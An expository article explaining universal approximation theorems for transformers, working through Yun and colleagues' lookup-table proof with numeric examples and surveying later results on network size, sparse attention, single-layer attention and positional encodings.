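# Transformers as universal approximators: what the theorems prove and what they leave unquantified

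## What does it mean to call a transformer a universal approximator?

A universal approximation theorem concerns a family of functions, usually those that one kind of neural network can compute. It states that for every target function in some class, and for every error greater than zero, the family contains a function within that error of the target. The best-known theorems of this kind date from 1989 and cover networks with a single hidden layer. Since 2019, mathematicians have proved similar theorems for the transformer, the architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced and most large language models use.

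Most of these results are existence theorems, which prove that a good enough network exists without specifying its size. A size bound is a formula relating network size to error. An upper bound gives a size that is enough to reach a given error, and a lower bound gives a size below which no network in the family can reach that error.

### Inside a transformer block

A transformer works on a sequence of n tokens. In a language model a token is a word or a piece of one. For the mathematics it is a column of d real numbers, so the whole input is a table X with d rows and n columns, or d₀ = d·n numbers in all. The network passes this table through a stack of blocks, each of which returns a table of the same shape. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?*, proved the first universality theorem for transformers, and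 their block amounts to two lines:

Y = X + the sum over all heads of O·V·X · softmax[(K·X)ᵀ(Q·X)]

Z = Y + W₂ · ReLU(W₁·Y + b₁) + b₂

The line for Y is self-attention. Each head has its own four weight matrices, Q, K, V and O. Q and K turn each token into a query and a key, which are short lists of m numbers. To update token j, the head takes the dot product of j's query with the key of every token in the sequence, including j, to get n scores. Softmax raises e to each score and divides each result by their sum, giving n positive weights that add up to one. V turns each token into a third list, its value. The head uses the weights to average the values, and O maps the average back to d numbers. Attention is the only part of the block that passes information between tokens.

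The line for Z is the feed-forward layer, a small network that treats each column separately. It multiplies the column by W₁, adds b₁, replaces negative numbers with zero (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU), multiplies by W₂ and adds b₂, using the same weights for every token. The lone X and Y after the equals signs are the residual connections, which add each layer's input to its result. Yun and colleagues omit layer normalization, a rescaling step in the 2017 design, to simplify the analysis. He, Jiao and colleagues (2026) also omit it in *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers*, although they aim to treat the standard architecture.

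The parameters are the entries of these matrices together with b₁ and b₂. A block with h heads of size m and r hidden units in its feed-forward layer has 4hmd + 2rd + r + d parameters. With d = 2, two heads of size 1 and four hidden units, the total is 38. The sequence length n does not appear in the formula because the same weights apply to every token. In the 2017 design, with d = 512 and r = 2,048, one feed-forward layer has about 2.1 million parameters. W is the total number of parameters in the network.

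Depth is the number of blocks. Width, written w, is the number of units side by side in a layer, though papers differ on whether that means d, the hidden size r, or the heads as well. As an example of current scale, Alibaba's Qwen team lists 2.4 trillion parameters, d = 8,192 and 92 layers in the August 2026 model card for Qwen3.8. That model differs from the textbook block in several ways. For instance, 69 of its layers use a linear form of attention.

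### The definition and the order of its parts

Take a family of networks, a class F of target functions and a domain D of inputs. The family is a universal approximator for F on D if

for every f in F and every ε > 0, there is a network g in the family whose distance from f on D is at most ε.

The definition fixes the target function and the permitted error ε before the network, so the network can depend on both. Reversing the order would require a single network to lie within ε of every target. This is impossible when ε is 0.4, for example, because no function lies within 0.4 of both the constant 0 and the constant 1.

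A trained model with fixed weights computes one function, so it can approximate only functions close to that one and cannot be a universal approximator. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (Abbasi and Hooshmand, 2025) defines a transformer as universal if suitable parameters exist for each target function and each ε, so "a transformer" in this definition refers to a family of models.

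In an intermediate case, the size stays fixed and only the weights vary. *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that with ReLU and the other classical activation functions, the worst-case error of a fixed-size network never falls below some positive floor, however large its weights. With a specially designed activation function, a network with four hidden layers and at most 8d₀ + 7 nonzero parameters can reach any error ε, and the same method yields a transformer of fixed size. But the largest weight, R, grows without limit as ε shrinks. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026), the weights are random and frozen, but this is not a similar exception, because the prompt varies with the target and takes the place of the parameters.

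The definition comes from mathematical analysis, where one set is dense in another if its members come arbitrarily close to every member of the other, as the fractions do to the real numbers. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, and Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, independently proved that networks with one hidden layer are dense in the continuous functions. Cybenko assumed that the networks could not approximate some continuous function and derived a contradiction. His proof shows that a suitable network exists without constructing one, so it doesn't give the number of units needed. He acknowledged this limit and suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". Hornik and colleagues also left the number of units open.

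Their theorems did not show that transformers are universal approximators. A feed-forward layer that processes one token at a time cannot compute anything that depends on two, and attention relates tokens only through pairwise dot products, with weights that all positions share. It took a separate proof to show that stacking these blocks overcomes those restrictions.

### The conditions in the theorems

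Every universality theorem restricts the targets and the inputs. The domain D is nearly always compact, meaning closed and bounded. The usual choice is the cube [0,1]^d₀, in which every input number lies between 0 and 1. Boundedness matters because a ReLU network on the real line computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces. Far enough out in either direction, that function is a single straight line, which cannot stay close to a sine wave.

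The target function must usually be continuous, meaning that small changes in input cause small changes in output. The sequence length n is also fixed in advance, so a network that approximates a target on sequences of four tokens may not approximate it on sequences of five.

Transformers also have a restriction of their own. Without information about position, a block is permutation equivariant, which means that reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. Such a network gives the word "dog" the same output in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", and it can approximate only targets that have this symmetry too. The standard remedy is a positional encoding, a d × n table of numbers that the network adds to X before the first block, so that the same word has a different column in each position. Yun and colleagues proved one theorem for equivariant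 targets without the encoding and another for all continuous targets with it.

Then there is the distance between f and g. Two measures are in common use:

uniform error = the largest value of |f(X) − g(X)| over all X in D

average (L^p) error = (∫ |f(X) − g(X)|^p dX)^(1/p), with the integral over D

For p = 1 on the unit cube, the average error is the mean of the gap. Larger values of p give large gaps more weight. A uniform bound on the cube implies an average bound of the same size, but the average error can be tiny while the gap is large on a small set of inputs. Suppose the target jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, and the approximation rises linearly from 0 at x = 0.5 to 1 at x = 0.51. The average error is 0.005, but the gap is almost 1 just to the right of 0.5. No continuous function could bring the uniform error for this target below 0.5. Cybenko's theorem for continuous targets bounds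 the uniform error, while the transformer theorems of Yun and colleagues and of He and colleagues bound the average error.

Continuity is enough for an existence theorem but too weak for a size bound, because it sets no limit on how fast a function may wiggle. Whatever size of network one names, some continuous function between 0 and 1 oscillates too quickly for it. Size bounds therefore assume more, most often that the target belongs to a Hölder class:

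|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K · |x − y|^α for all x and y in D, with α between 0 and 1.

At α = 1 the function is Lipschitz, meaning its value changes by at most K per unit of distance. At lower α it may be rougher. The square root on [0,1] has α = 1/2 and K = 1, and moving from 0 to 0.01 changes its value by 0.1. He et al. also require |f| ≤ K, and they extend the definition to α above 1 by applying the condition to derivatives.

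### Counting steps and cells

The simplest size bound uses a staircase, the opening example in both Sutherland's *Universal Approximation* (2025) and Mukherjee and Talukdar's *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026). Let f be a Lipschitz function on [0,1] with constant K. Divide the interval into ⌈K/ε⌉ equal pieces (rounding K/ε up), and on each piece let the approximation equal the value of f at the left end. Any x is at most ε/K from the left end of its piece, so the approximation differs from f by at most ε.

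With K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the staircase has ten pieces. For f(x) = x²/2, its value at x = 0.79 is f(0.7) = 0.245, while the true value is about 0.312, so the error of 0.067 is within ε. A network with one hidden layer can build the staircase from threshold units, each of which switches from 0 to 1 at the start of one piece. Each unit's output weight is the height of its step, so the unit at 0.7 has weight f(0.7) − f(0.6) = 0.065. With ε = 0.01, the construction uses a hundred units. For a different f with the same K, only the step heights change. The definition allows the network to depend on the target and the error in this way.

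Covering the whole class takes ten steps, but a particular function may need fewer. This f rises by only 0.5 in total, so five steps are enough if each new step starts where f has risen another 0.1. Sutherland notes more generally that a flat stretch needs no new steps.

With more inputs the pieces become cells of a grid. Cut each side of the cube [0,1]^d₀ into intervals of length s, and give each cell the value of f at one corner. For a Hölder function with K = 1, the error stays below ε if s^α ≤ ε, so s = ε^(1/α), and the number of cells is

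(1/s)^d₀ = ε^(−d₀/α).

The running example for all size bounds will be a sequence of four tokens with two numbers each, so d₀ = 8, with α = 1 and ε = 0.1. The grid then has ten intervals per side and 10⁸ cells. At α = 1/2 it has 10¹⁶ cells. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which is known as the curse of dimensionality. Four tokens of the 2017 transformer, at 512 numbers each, would give 10²⁰⁴⁸ cells even at α = 1.

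Sutherland describes a ReLU network with two hidden layers that carries out the grid construction with roughly one unit per cell. The network needs very large weights, and the guarantee covers only the average error. Because a network can share parameters among cells, the number of cells is not the number of parameters required. If each cell did need its own parameter, Qwen's 2.4 trillion parameters would be enough for twelve inputs at this accuracy but not thirteen. Even with sharing, Sutherland notes, exponential growth with dimension is unavoidable for arbitrary continuous functions.

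The count of 10⁸ also depends on the convention that the distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any one coordinate. With ordinary straight-line distance, opposite corners of an eight-dimensional cell are √8, or about 2.8, times the side length apart. The grid then needs 29 intervals per side instead of 10, and 29⁸ is about 5 × 10¹¹, five thousand times as many cells. Both counts are written O(ε⁻⁸). O(·) means "at most some constant times", Ω(·) means "at least some constant times", Θ(·) means both at once, and a tilde over the letter means that logarithmic factors are also left out. The constant may not depend on ε, but it may depend on d₀, α and K, often steeply. An O(·) bound therefore shows how size grows as the error shrinks, but without the constant it does not give the size of any actual network.

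### Existence, size and training

The phrase "universal approximator" can conflate three questions: whether a good network exists, how large it is, and whether training finds it. Hutter separates these questions in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory* and adds that being able to represent a function is necessary for learning it but not sufficient.

The existence of an approximating network is a weak result on its own. Sutherland gives the example of predicting the next bit of a very smart person's reply to any text of up to 128,000 bytes. Some neural network can come close to this, but so can some enormous decision tree, and nobody regards decision trees as a route to general intelligence.

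The staircase for x²/2 shows that a suitable network can exist and still be hard to find by training. Ten units are enough to build it. But gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how the error responds to a tiny change in it. A tiny change in a threshold almost always leaves the output at any given training point unchanged, so gradient descent has no information about where to put the steps. Smoother units remove this obstacle, but Sutherland points out that finding the best weights is NP-hard in general, even for a single ReLU unit with squared error, and no known method does it efficiently in every case.

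Li and colleagues split the prediction error of a fitted network into an approximation part, which shrinks as the family of networks grows richer, and an estimation part, which grows because it is harder to choose a good member of a richer family from a finite sample. Their guarantee covers both parts, but it assumes the network already fits the sample almost as well as any member of the family can.

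## How did the first proof work, and how large a network does it build?

Yun and colleagues posted their proof in December 2019 and presented it at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2020. One of their two theorems covers permutation equivariant targets that are continuous and zero outside some bounded set. For every such target, every finite p ≥ 1 and every ε > 0, there is a transformer whose average (L^p) error is at most ε and whose blocks all have two heads of size one and four hidden units. With d = 2, this is the 38-parameter block from the previous section. The other theorem gives the same result for any continuous target on a compact domain, using a trainable positional encoding.

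The blocks stay this small whatever the target, the sequence length or the error. Only the depth varies, and neither theorem bounds it. But the proof builds the network layer by layer, so we can find its size by counting the layers.

The first proof builds a network that works as a lookup table. The network rounds every input number to a point on a grid, uses attention to give each rounded sequence its own code, and replaces each code with its stored output.

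### From a continuous target to a table

The proof first replaces the target f with a grid approximation like the one in the previous section, with cells of width δ. Because f is continuous on a closed and bounded domain, it is uniformly continuous, so for any ε a single cell width δ keeps f within ε of a constant on every cell. The proof uses only the existence of such a δ and gives no formula for it.

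Equivariance makes the table shorter because reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way. One entry therefore covers every ordering of the same tokens, which is 24 cells when there are four different tokens.

### Rounding the input

The rounding uses feed-forward layers. For each grid value kδ there is a layer that changes an entry t of the input as follows:

t ← t + φ(t), where φ(t) = kδ − t if kδ ≤ t < (k+1)δ, and φ(t) = 0 otherwise.

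The residual connection supplies the standalone t on the right-hand side. With δ = 0.1, the layer for k = 7 moves 0.79 to 0.7 and leaves 0.64 unchanged. Because the tokens share weights, one such layer treats the same row of X for all n tokens. Each of the d rows takes 1/δ layers, so the stage has about d/δ layers, or 20 in the running example with d = 2 and δ = 0.1.

The function φ consists of three straight pieces with a jump between neighbors, so ReLU units can only approximate it. The proof replaces each of the two jumps with a steep ramp, which has a corner at either end. Each corner takes one ReLU unit, which accounts for the four hidden units in the theorem. An input that lands on a ramp is mapped to a value between its own value and the grid value. Such inputs fill a thin strip at the edge of each cell. Steeper ramps narrow the strips but never remove them, which is one reason the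 theorem bounds the average error and not the uniform error.

### A code for the whole sequence

After rounding, each token is one of δ^(−d) grid points, or 100 in the running example. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, but the right output usually depends on the other tokens as well. The proof therefore has to build a contextual mapping, which assigns values to tokens so that all n values within a sequence differ and no value appears in two different sequences. For equivariant targets, two orderings of the same tokens count as one sequence.

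Attention does this through an operation that Yun and colleagues call a selective shift. It moves any token that has one chosen value l and leaves the rest where they are. Take d = 1, so that each token is a single number z, and replace softmax for the moment with hardmax, which puts all the weight on the highest score. A head updating token k scores each token j as

z_j · (z_k − b),

where b is a fixed offset, a bias term that the two-line formula for the block leaves out. If z_k is above b, the bracket is positive and the largest token in the sequence has the highest score. If z_k is below b, the smallest token has it. The head thus returns either the maximum or the minimum of the sequence, depending on which side of b token k lies.

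A selective shift uses two such heads, with offsets l − δ/2 and l + δ/2, and takes the difference of their outputs. The difference is max − max = 0 for a token above both offsets and min − min = 0 for a token below both. Only a token equal to l lies between them, and its difference is max − min. The layer multiplies this difference by δ^(−d) and adds the result to the token.

Suppose δ = 0.1 and the two tokens are 0.2 and 0.5, so the multiplier is 10. The network applies one selective shift for each grid value l, in order from 0 to 0.9. The shifts at 0 and 0.1 change nothing. At l = 0.2 the offsets are 0.15 and 0.25. Token 0.2 is above 0.15, so one head returns 0.5. It is below 0.25, so the other head returns 0.2. The difference is 0.3, and the token moves to 0.2 + 10 × 0.3 = 3.2. Token 0.5 is above both offsets, so both heads return 0.5 and the token does not move.

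The sequence is now (3.2, 0.5), and nothing changes until l = 0.5. Token 3.2 is above both offsets. Token 0.5 receives the new maximum minus the new minimum, 3.2 − 0.5 = 2.7, and becomes 0.5 + 10 × 2.7 = 27.5. Both tokens are now outside the grid, so the remaining shifts have no effect and the result is (3.2, 27.5).

The number 27.5 determines the pair. If the rounded tokens are a/10 and b/10 with a < b, the algebra above gives a final value of (90(b − a) + b)/10. Multiplying 27.5 by 10 and dividing by 90 leaves a quotient b − a = 3 and a remainder b = 5, so a = 2. No other pair gives 27.5, because b is never more than 9. The same layers map (0.2, 0.6) to (4.2, 36.6), so the token 0.2 gets 4.2 instead of 3.2 because its neighbor has changed. They map (0.5, 0.2) to (27.5, 3.2), the original codes in the other order, as equivariance requires.

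In a longer sequence, the first token to move records only the smallest and largest values, so its code can't identify the sequence, but the last token to move carries the whole sequence. One more attention layer fixes the problem by adding a large multiple of the largest value to every token. With a multiple of 1,000, the pair (3.2, 27.5) becomes (27,503.2, 27,527.5). The largest values of any two pairs differ by at least 0.1, and multiplying by 1,000 widens that gap to at least 100, so the codes of each pair lie in a separate range.

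When each token has several numbers, the heads first combine them into one. For d = 2 and δ = 0.1, they add the first number to ten times the second, so (0.3, 0.7) becomes 7.3 and each of the 100 possible tokens gets its own value between 0 and 9.9. The network then needs one attention layer per value for the selective shifts and one more to spread the result, for a total of δ^(−d) + 1, or 101. Each shift in the running example multiplies the numbers by about 100, so after four shifts the code can approach a billion, while neighboring codes may be only 0.1 apart. The block can stay narrow because a single number with many digits holds the entire sequence.

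The operation fails when tokens coincide, because max − min is then zero and neither token moves. This happens, for example, when both round to 0.5. The proof lets the network output zero for sequences with repeated tokens, which works only if such sequences are rare. If four tokens each fall at random into one of 100 cells, they are all different with probability 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97, so about 5.9% of inputs contain a repeat. For a target whose size is around 1 on those inputs, they alone contribute about 0.06 to the average error at p = 1 and about 0.24 at p = 2. A grid of width 0.1 can therefore fail to achieve an error of 0.1 even when the target is nearly flat inside every cell. Repeats become rarer as δ shrinks, so the existence theorem still holds.

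A suitable positional encoding removes the difficulty by shifting each position into its own range of numbers. Tokens in different positions are then never equal, and (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.2) receive unrelated codes, so the network can store different outputs for different orders.

### Looking up the output

Every token now carries a code, a number that determines both the token and its sequence, so feed-forward layers can produce the output without further exchange between tokens. For each possible code, the proof adds one layer that acts only on tokens whose code lies in a small interval around that value. The layer subtracts the token's current contents and adds the d output numbers that the table holds for that code. In the two-token example, one layer would turn 27,503.2 into the output for 0.2 when the other token is 0.5, and another layer would do the same for 27,527.5.

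The network needs a separate layer for every token in every grid sequence. There are δ^(−dn) grid sequences of n tokens each, which gives n·δ^(−dn) layers. Equivariance reduces this number by a factor of n!.

| Stage | Number of layers | Running example with δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding (feed-forward) | about d/δ | 20 |
| Coding (attention) | δ^(−d) + 1 | 101 |
| Lookup (feed-forward), equivariant target | O(n · δ^(−dn) / n!) | about 1.7 × 10⁷ |
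| Lookup (feed-forward), order matters | O(n · δ^(−dn)) | about 4 × 10⁸ |

The figures in the last column ignore the constants. The formula for the equivariant case also counts sequences with repeated tokens. Excluding those leaves 3,921,225 sets of four different tokens, so at one layer per token the lookup has 15.7 million layers. If order matters, the rounding and coding stages also grow, because each position has its own range, but they stay in the hundreds of layers.

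At 38 parameters per block, 4 × 10⁸ blocks have about 15 billion parameters. This is less than 1% of the 2.4 trillion in Qwen3.8, but the network is over four million times as deep as that model, which has 92 layers. Adding a fifth token would increase the lookup to 5 × 10¹⁰ layers.

The lookup accounts for nearly all the depth, so shortening the other stages hardly changes the total. Kajitsuka and Sato (2023), in *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?*, trace the long attention stage to hardmax. They show that a single hardmax layer can never be a contextual mapping but a single softmax layer can, as long as no sequence contains a repeated token. Kim and colleagues (2023) had already reduced the number of attention layers to 2n, or 8 for four tokens. Replacing the 101 attention layers with one still leaves the 4 × 10⁸ lookup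 layers.

### Restoring softmax

The network so far uses hardmax, but real transformers use softmax. The last step of the proof multiplies the scores by a large number λ before applying softmax. As λ grows, softmax puts more of its weight on the highest score, and its output approaches that of hardmax.

In the worked example, at the offset 0.25, token 0.2's attention score is −0.01 for itself and −0.025 for token 0.5. Ordinary softmax turns these scores into weights of 50.4% and 49.6%, nearly a plain average. Sharpening the softmax enough to put 99.9% of the weight on the smaller token takes a λ of about 460. Errors in one layer also carry through all the later ones, so the whole network may need a far larger λ. The proof uses only the fact that a large enough λ exists. He and colleagues object that the resulting weight matrices are extremely large.

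### Is the count the best possible?

Yun and colleagues argue that exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case and that their construction has the optimal order of parameters. They reason that if the target is only assumed to be continuous, approximating it by a constant on each cell requires memorizing the outputs for every cell. There are δ^(−dn) cells with dn output numbers each, for a total of dn · δ^(−dn) numbers, divided by n! for equivariant targets. Their network has n · δ^(−dn) layers, again divided by n! for equivariant targets, and the number of parameters per layer is proportional to d, so its total parameter count matches the number of stored outputs up to a constant factor.

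They also compare this total with an earlier theorem. Lin and Jegelka (2018), in *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator*, proved that a very deep network with residual connections can approximate any integrable function even with only one neuron in each hidden layer. Applied to a sequence flattened into dn numbers, their technique leads to about δ^(−dn) layers with a number of parameters proportional to dn, which is the same order as for the transformer when the order of the tokens matters. For equivariant targets, the transformer saves a factor of n! because all its layers treat the tokens alike. This factor is 24 for four tokens and about 3.6 million for ten.

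The optimality argument relies on counting the entries of a table and on assumptions that can fail. It does not give a lower bound for all networks.

The construction treats the target as having no structure beyond continuity, so the value in one cell is no guide to the value in the next. Many functions have more structure, such as the one that adds the average of all the tokens to each token. Its table has 10⁸ cells in the running example, yet one attention layer computes the function exactly. If all scores are equal, softmax gives every token the weight 1/n and the head returns the average.

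It also assumes that a network needs one parameter for each number it stores. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, show that this is false for well-separated inputs. They prove that a transformer can memorize arbitrary labels for every token in N sequences of length n with about √(nN) parameters, up to logarithmic factors, provided that any two different tokens are at least some fixed distance apart. Grid points meet that condition, since different tokens differ by at least δ. For the 10⁸ grid sequences of four tokens, √(nN) is 20,000, while the lookup stage has 4 × 10⁸ layers. An older theorem by Sontag shows that without the separation, memorizing N arbitrary points takes at least (N − 1)/2 parameters.

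The number of parameters can even stay fixed while the error shrinks. In *On Expressive Power of Looped Transformers* (2024), Xu and Sato reuse the plan of rounding, coding and looking up for a looped transformer, which applies one block repeatedly with the same weights. Their network has O(d) parameters for equivariant targets, whatever the accuracy or the sequence length, but greater accuracy requires more running time and more precise weights. By their formula, cells of width 0.1 in the running example take about 2 × 10¹¹ passes through the block, and the number of bits per weight is of order 10¹⁰. The fixed-size transformer of Li and colleagues also needs large weights, the largest of which can have a logarithm of order ε^(−d₀/α).

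A network that stored one table entry per parameter would need δ^(−dn) parameters, but a network can encode a table with far fewer parameters than entries. Kajitsuka and Sato's memorization theorem halves the exponent to give δ^(−dn/2). That count still grows exponentially, and at δ = 0.1 it increases tenfold for every two numbers added to the input.

### Cell width is not error

All these counts are in terms of the cell width δ, but the theorem is stated in terms of the error ε. Choosing δ for a given ε requires knowing how fast the target varies, and continuity alone sets no limit on that. If one target is twice as steep as another, its cells must be half as wide for the same error, and with eight input numbers this multiplies the count by 2⁸ = 256.

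Nath, Khadilkar and Bhattacharyya (2024) make this dependence explicit in *Transformers are Expressive, But Are They Expressive Enough for Regression?*, where they derive an upper bound on δ that shrinks as the target's derivatives grow. In their example each token is one number, the target's slope is at most 1 and ε is 0.1, which gives δ ≤ 0.2. The construction of Yun and colleagues then has on the order of n · 5ⁿ layers for n tokens, or about 10⁸ for ten tokens. The paper concludes that transformer encoders, the kind of transformer in the theorem, cannot approximate smooth functions, but this misreads the count, which is the size of one construction and not the minimum an encoder needs.

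The conclusion does not follow, because a smooth target is continuous and the universality theorems therefore cover it on a bounded domain. A network with 10⁸ layers that achieves the required error proves that transformers can approximate the target. The layer count is the size of one construction, so it does not rule out a much smaller network. Nath and colleagues also trained full transformers on smooth functions and found that the trained networks approximated them with coarse steps. Those experiments covered only certain sizes and one training procedure, so they do not show whether a better network of the same size exists.

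## What can be removed from a transformer without losing universality?

Proofs since Yun and colleagues' first theorem show that transformers can stay universal with most of the connections between tokens removed, with only one attention layer, without feed-forward layers, or without training the weights. Each of these changes requires something else to grow.

### Fewer connections between tokens

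In dense attention, every token attends to every token, so a sequence of 1,000 tokens needs a million scores per head. Sparse attention restricts each token to attending to only some of them. The attention pattern is a graph with one node per token and an edge wherever one token attends to another.

In 2020, Yun and colleagues proved that a number of edges proportional to n can be enough for universality. Abbasi and Hooshmand list the three conditions that this result places on the graph: every token attends to itself; some ordered path along the edges visits every token once (a Hamiltonian path); and information from each token can reach every other, directly or through intermediate tokens. The 2020 proof keeps the plan of rounding, coding and looking up, and uses a fixed number of extra sparse layers to route information as one dense layer would.

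In the star pattern, one hub token connects to all the others, and the others also form a ring. With 1,000 tokens, this takes about 5,000 connections per layer. Removing the ring leaves about 3,000, but then there is no Hamiltonian path, because moving between any two other tokens requires passing through the hub.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) proved in *A unified framework on the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures* that the path is unnecessary. If every token can reach every other within some number m of sparse layers, the network needs only those m attention layers and sufficiently many feed-forward layers to be universal.

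Sparse attention therefore needs more attention layers, and how many depends on the pattern. With the star, two layers are enough. If each token attends only to the five tokens on either side, a layer has about 11,000 connections, but information takes 200 layers to cross the sequence. Those layers have 2.2 million connections in total, more than twice as many as one dense layer.

### A single attention layer

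Alberti and colleagues introduced the Sumformer in 2023 as a tool for proving that other architectures are universal. It replaces pairwise attention with a single summary S of the sequence, computed by applying a function φ to every token and adding the results. The output for token x is ψ(x, S), where ψ is a second function.

A sum over tokens can identify a whole sequence. For the tokens 0.2 and 0.5 and φ(x) = (x, x²), the sum is S = φ(0.2) + φ(0.5) = (0.7, 0.29). The product of the two tokens must be (0.7² − 0.29)/2 = 0.1, so they are the solutions of t² − 0.7t + 0.1 = 0, which are 0.2 and 0.5. For n tokens of one number each, the sums of the first n powers are enough to recover the tokens. If each token has two numbers x and y, φ must return every product xᵃyᵇ with a + b between 1 and n. S has 14 entries in the running example, but it would have about 4.7 × 10¹³ for 100 tokens of ten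 numbers each.

Abbasi and Hooshmand show that approximating continuous functions directly requires a long S. For discrete functions, S can be a single number, but the feed-forward layers must then grow exponentially.

One attention layer can average the values φ(x), which gives S/n, and feed-forward layers before and after it can compute φ and ψ. Alberti and colleagues used this to prove that a standard transformer with one attention layer is universal. They also proved universality for Linformer and Performer, which need less computation. Linformer compresses the n keys and values into a smaller number before computing scores, and Performer replaces the exponentials in softmax with products that are faster to compute.

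The single softmax layer of Kajitsuka and Sato, from the previous section, needs only one head, and its weight matrices can have low rank, though the lookup stays as long as before. A 512 × 512 matrix has 262,144 entries, but if its rank is 8, it is the product of a 512 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 512 matrix, which have 8,192 entries between them.

### Attention without feed-forward layers

*Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes the feed-forward layers by making attention imitate a ReLU. Let z = w·x + t be the input to a ReLU unit, and suppose the output should be z clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The construction places p anchors at 0, 1/p, 2/p and so on up to (p − 1)/p, and attention should return the anchor nearest to z.

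The nearest anchor has the smallest squared distance, (z − L)² = z² − 2zL + L². The z² term is the same for every anchor, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the output of softmax, so z² can be dropped. The remainder, L² − 2zL, is linear in z for each anchor, so a dot product of a query and a key can compute it. With ten anchors and z = 0.34, the remainder is −0.114 for the anchor 0.3 and −0.112 for the anchor 0.4. A sharp enough softmax on the negatives of these numbers returns 0.3, an error of 0.04. If softmax splits its weight between the two anchors, the output lies between 0.3 and 0.4, which is still close to z.

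The error has one part that shrinks exponentially as the softmax sharpens and another that is at most 1/p, the gap between anchors. An accuracy of 0.001 therefore takes about a thousand anchors for a single clipped ReLU. With H heads the error falls to the order of 1/(pH), so ten heads with a hundred anchors each are about as accurate. Hu and colleagues used the universality of ReLU networks to prove that two attention layers, or one followed by another softmax, are also universal. Replacing each ReLU with attention does not reduce the number of ReLUs the target requires, and each one now needs its own anchors or heads.

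*Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that one attention layer with one head is enough for universal approximation. Each key represents an affine function aᵢ·x + bᵢ, and the input space is divided into regions according to which function is largest. A sharp softmax puts nearly all the weight on the largest function, and the value matrix holds the output for each region.

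These regions become the cells of a grid if we set aᵢ = 2cᵢ and bᵢ = −|cᵢ|², where cᵢ is the center of cell i. The score is then |x|² − |x − cᵢ|², which is largest for the nearest center. Near a boundary, softmax averages the outputs of neighboring cells, but these outputs are similar when the target is continuous. Liu and colleagues bounded the uniform error, whereas Yun and colleagues bounded only the average error.

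On the ten-interval grid of the running example, this construction has 10⁸ regions. If the regions share no parameters, each needs nine numbers for its affine function and eight for its output, about 1.7 billion in all. The construction needs one layer instead of the first proof's 4 × 10⁸, but that layer has to compare the input with 10⁸ keys.

These networks also contain a part that standard transformers lack. Before the attention layer, Liu and colleagues apply a linear layer that sums terms of the form P·X·Q, where X is the input table. Multiplying by Q mixes the tokens, with weights that depend on their positions. With enough terms, this layer can compute any linear function of all d₀ input numbers. Hu and colleagues also start with a linear map, which turns the n tokens into p columns. These theorems show that softmax can supply all the nonlinearity a universal network needs, but not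 that a standard transformer stays universal without its feed-forward layers.

### A test for any kind of attention

Each of these proofs builds a network for one architecture. Cheng and colleagues looked for a condition that would cover many architectures at once. Their condition, token distinguishability, requires that for any finite set of sequences in which no sequence repeats a token, some stack of attention layers can transform the sequences so that no two have a token in common unless one is a reordering of the other. This is close to the contextual mapping in the first proof, but it does not specify how the layers achieve it.

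The theorem states that a family with this property is universal for equivariant targets, in average error. It also requires at least two numbers per token and feed-forward layers that include a nonlinearity, as almost all practical ones do. Once every token has a value that depends on its whole sequence, feed-forward layers can map that value to the right output. If attention gives some token the same value throughout a region of inputs, no later layer can recover the difference between those inputs, so the network's output for that token is constant there.

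For most kinds of attention, it is enough to check pairs of sequences rather than every finite set. To see why, suppose each token is a single number, the two sequences are (0.2, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.8), and an attention layer adds θ times the average of a sequence to each of its tokens. The averages are 0.35 and 0.45. The token 0.2 in the first sequence collides with the token 0.1 in the second when 0.2 + 0.35θ = 0.1 + 0.45θ, which happens only at θ = 1. The other three possible collisions occur at θ = 4, −3 and −6, and every other θ keeps all the tokens distinct. A larger set of sequences rules out more values of θ, but still only finitely many.

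In general, two sequences collide when the parameters of the attention layer satisfy a certain equation. If the layer's output is an analytic function of those parameters (one that equals its power series), the equation holds either for every setting of the parameters or only on a set of zero volume. So if each pair of sequences can be separated by some setting, almost every setting separates all the pairs at once.

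Plain averaging fails this test. The sequences (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.9) both average 0.5, so the token 0.2 gets the same value in both, whatever θ is. Softmax passes because, when sharp, it can pick out the largest token, which is 0.8 in one sequence and 0.9 in the other. One attention layer is enough, as in Kajitsuka and Sato's theorem, and the same argument covers Performer, Linformer and Gaussian-kernel attention. The shortcut through pairs does not apply to some forms of linear attention because they are not analytic. Cheng and colleagues also leave out layer normalization.

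The proof is general, but it gives no network size. It shows that suitable parameters exist because the unsuitable ones have zero volume, without establishing how far the tokens end up from a collision. In the example, θ = 1.001 counts as suitable, although it leaves the two tokens only 0.0001 apart. The feed-forward layers then have to map two nearly equal values to outputs that may be very different, and the number of layers this takes depends on the gap. The theorem bounds the number of attention layers but requires only "sufficiently many" feed-forward layers, so it does not give even the layer count that Yun and colleagues' proof allows.

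### Positional encodings that break universality

Yun and colleagues' theorem uses an absolute positional encoding, which depends only on a token's own position. Many models instead use a relative encoding, which changes the attention score of two tokens according to the distance between them. Abbasi and Hooshmand report a proof by Luo and colleagues (2022) that transformers with this encoding cannot approximate some continuous functions.

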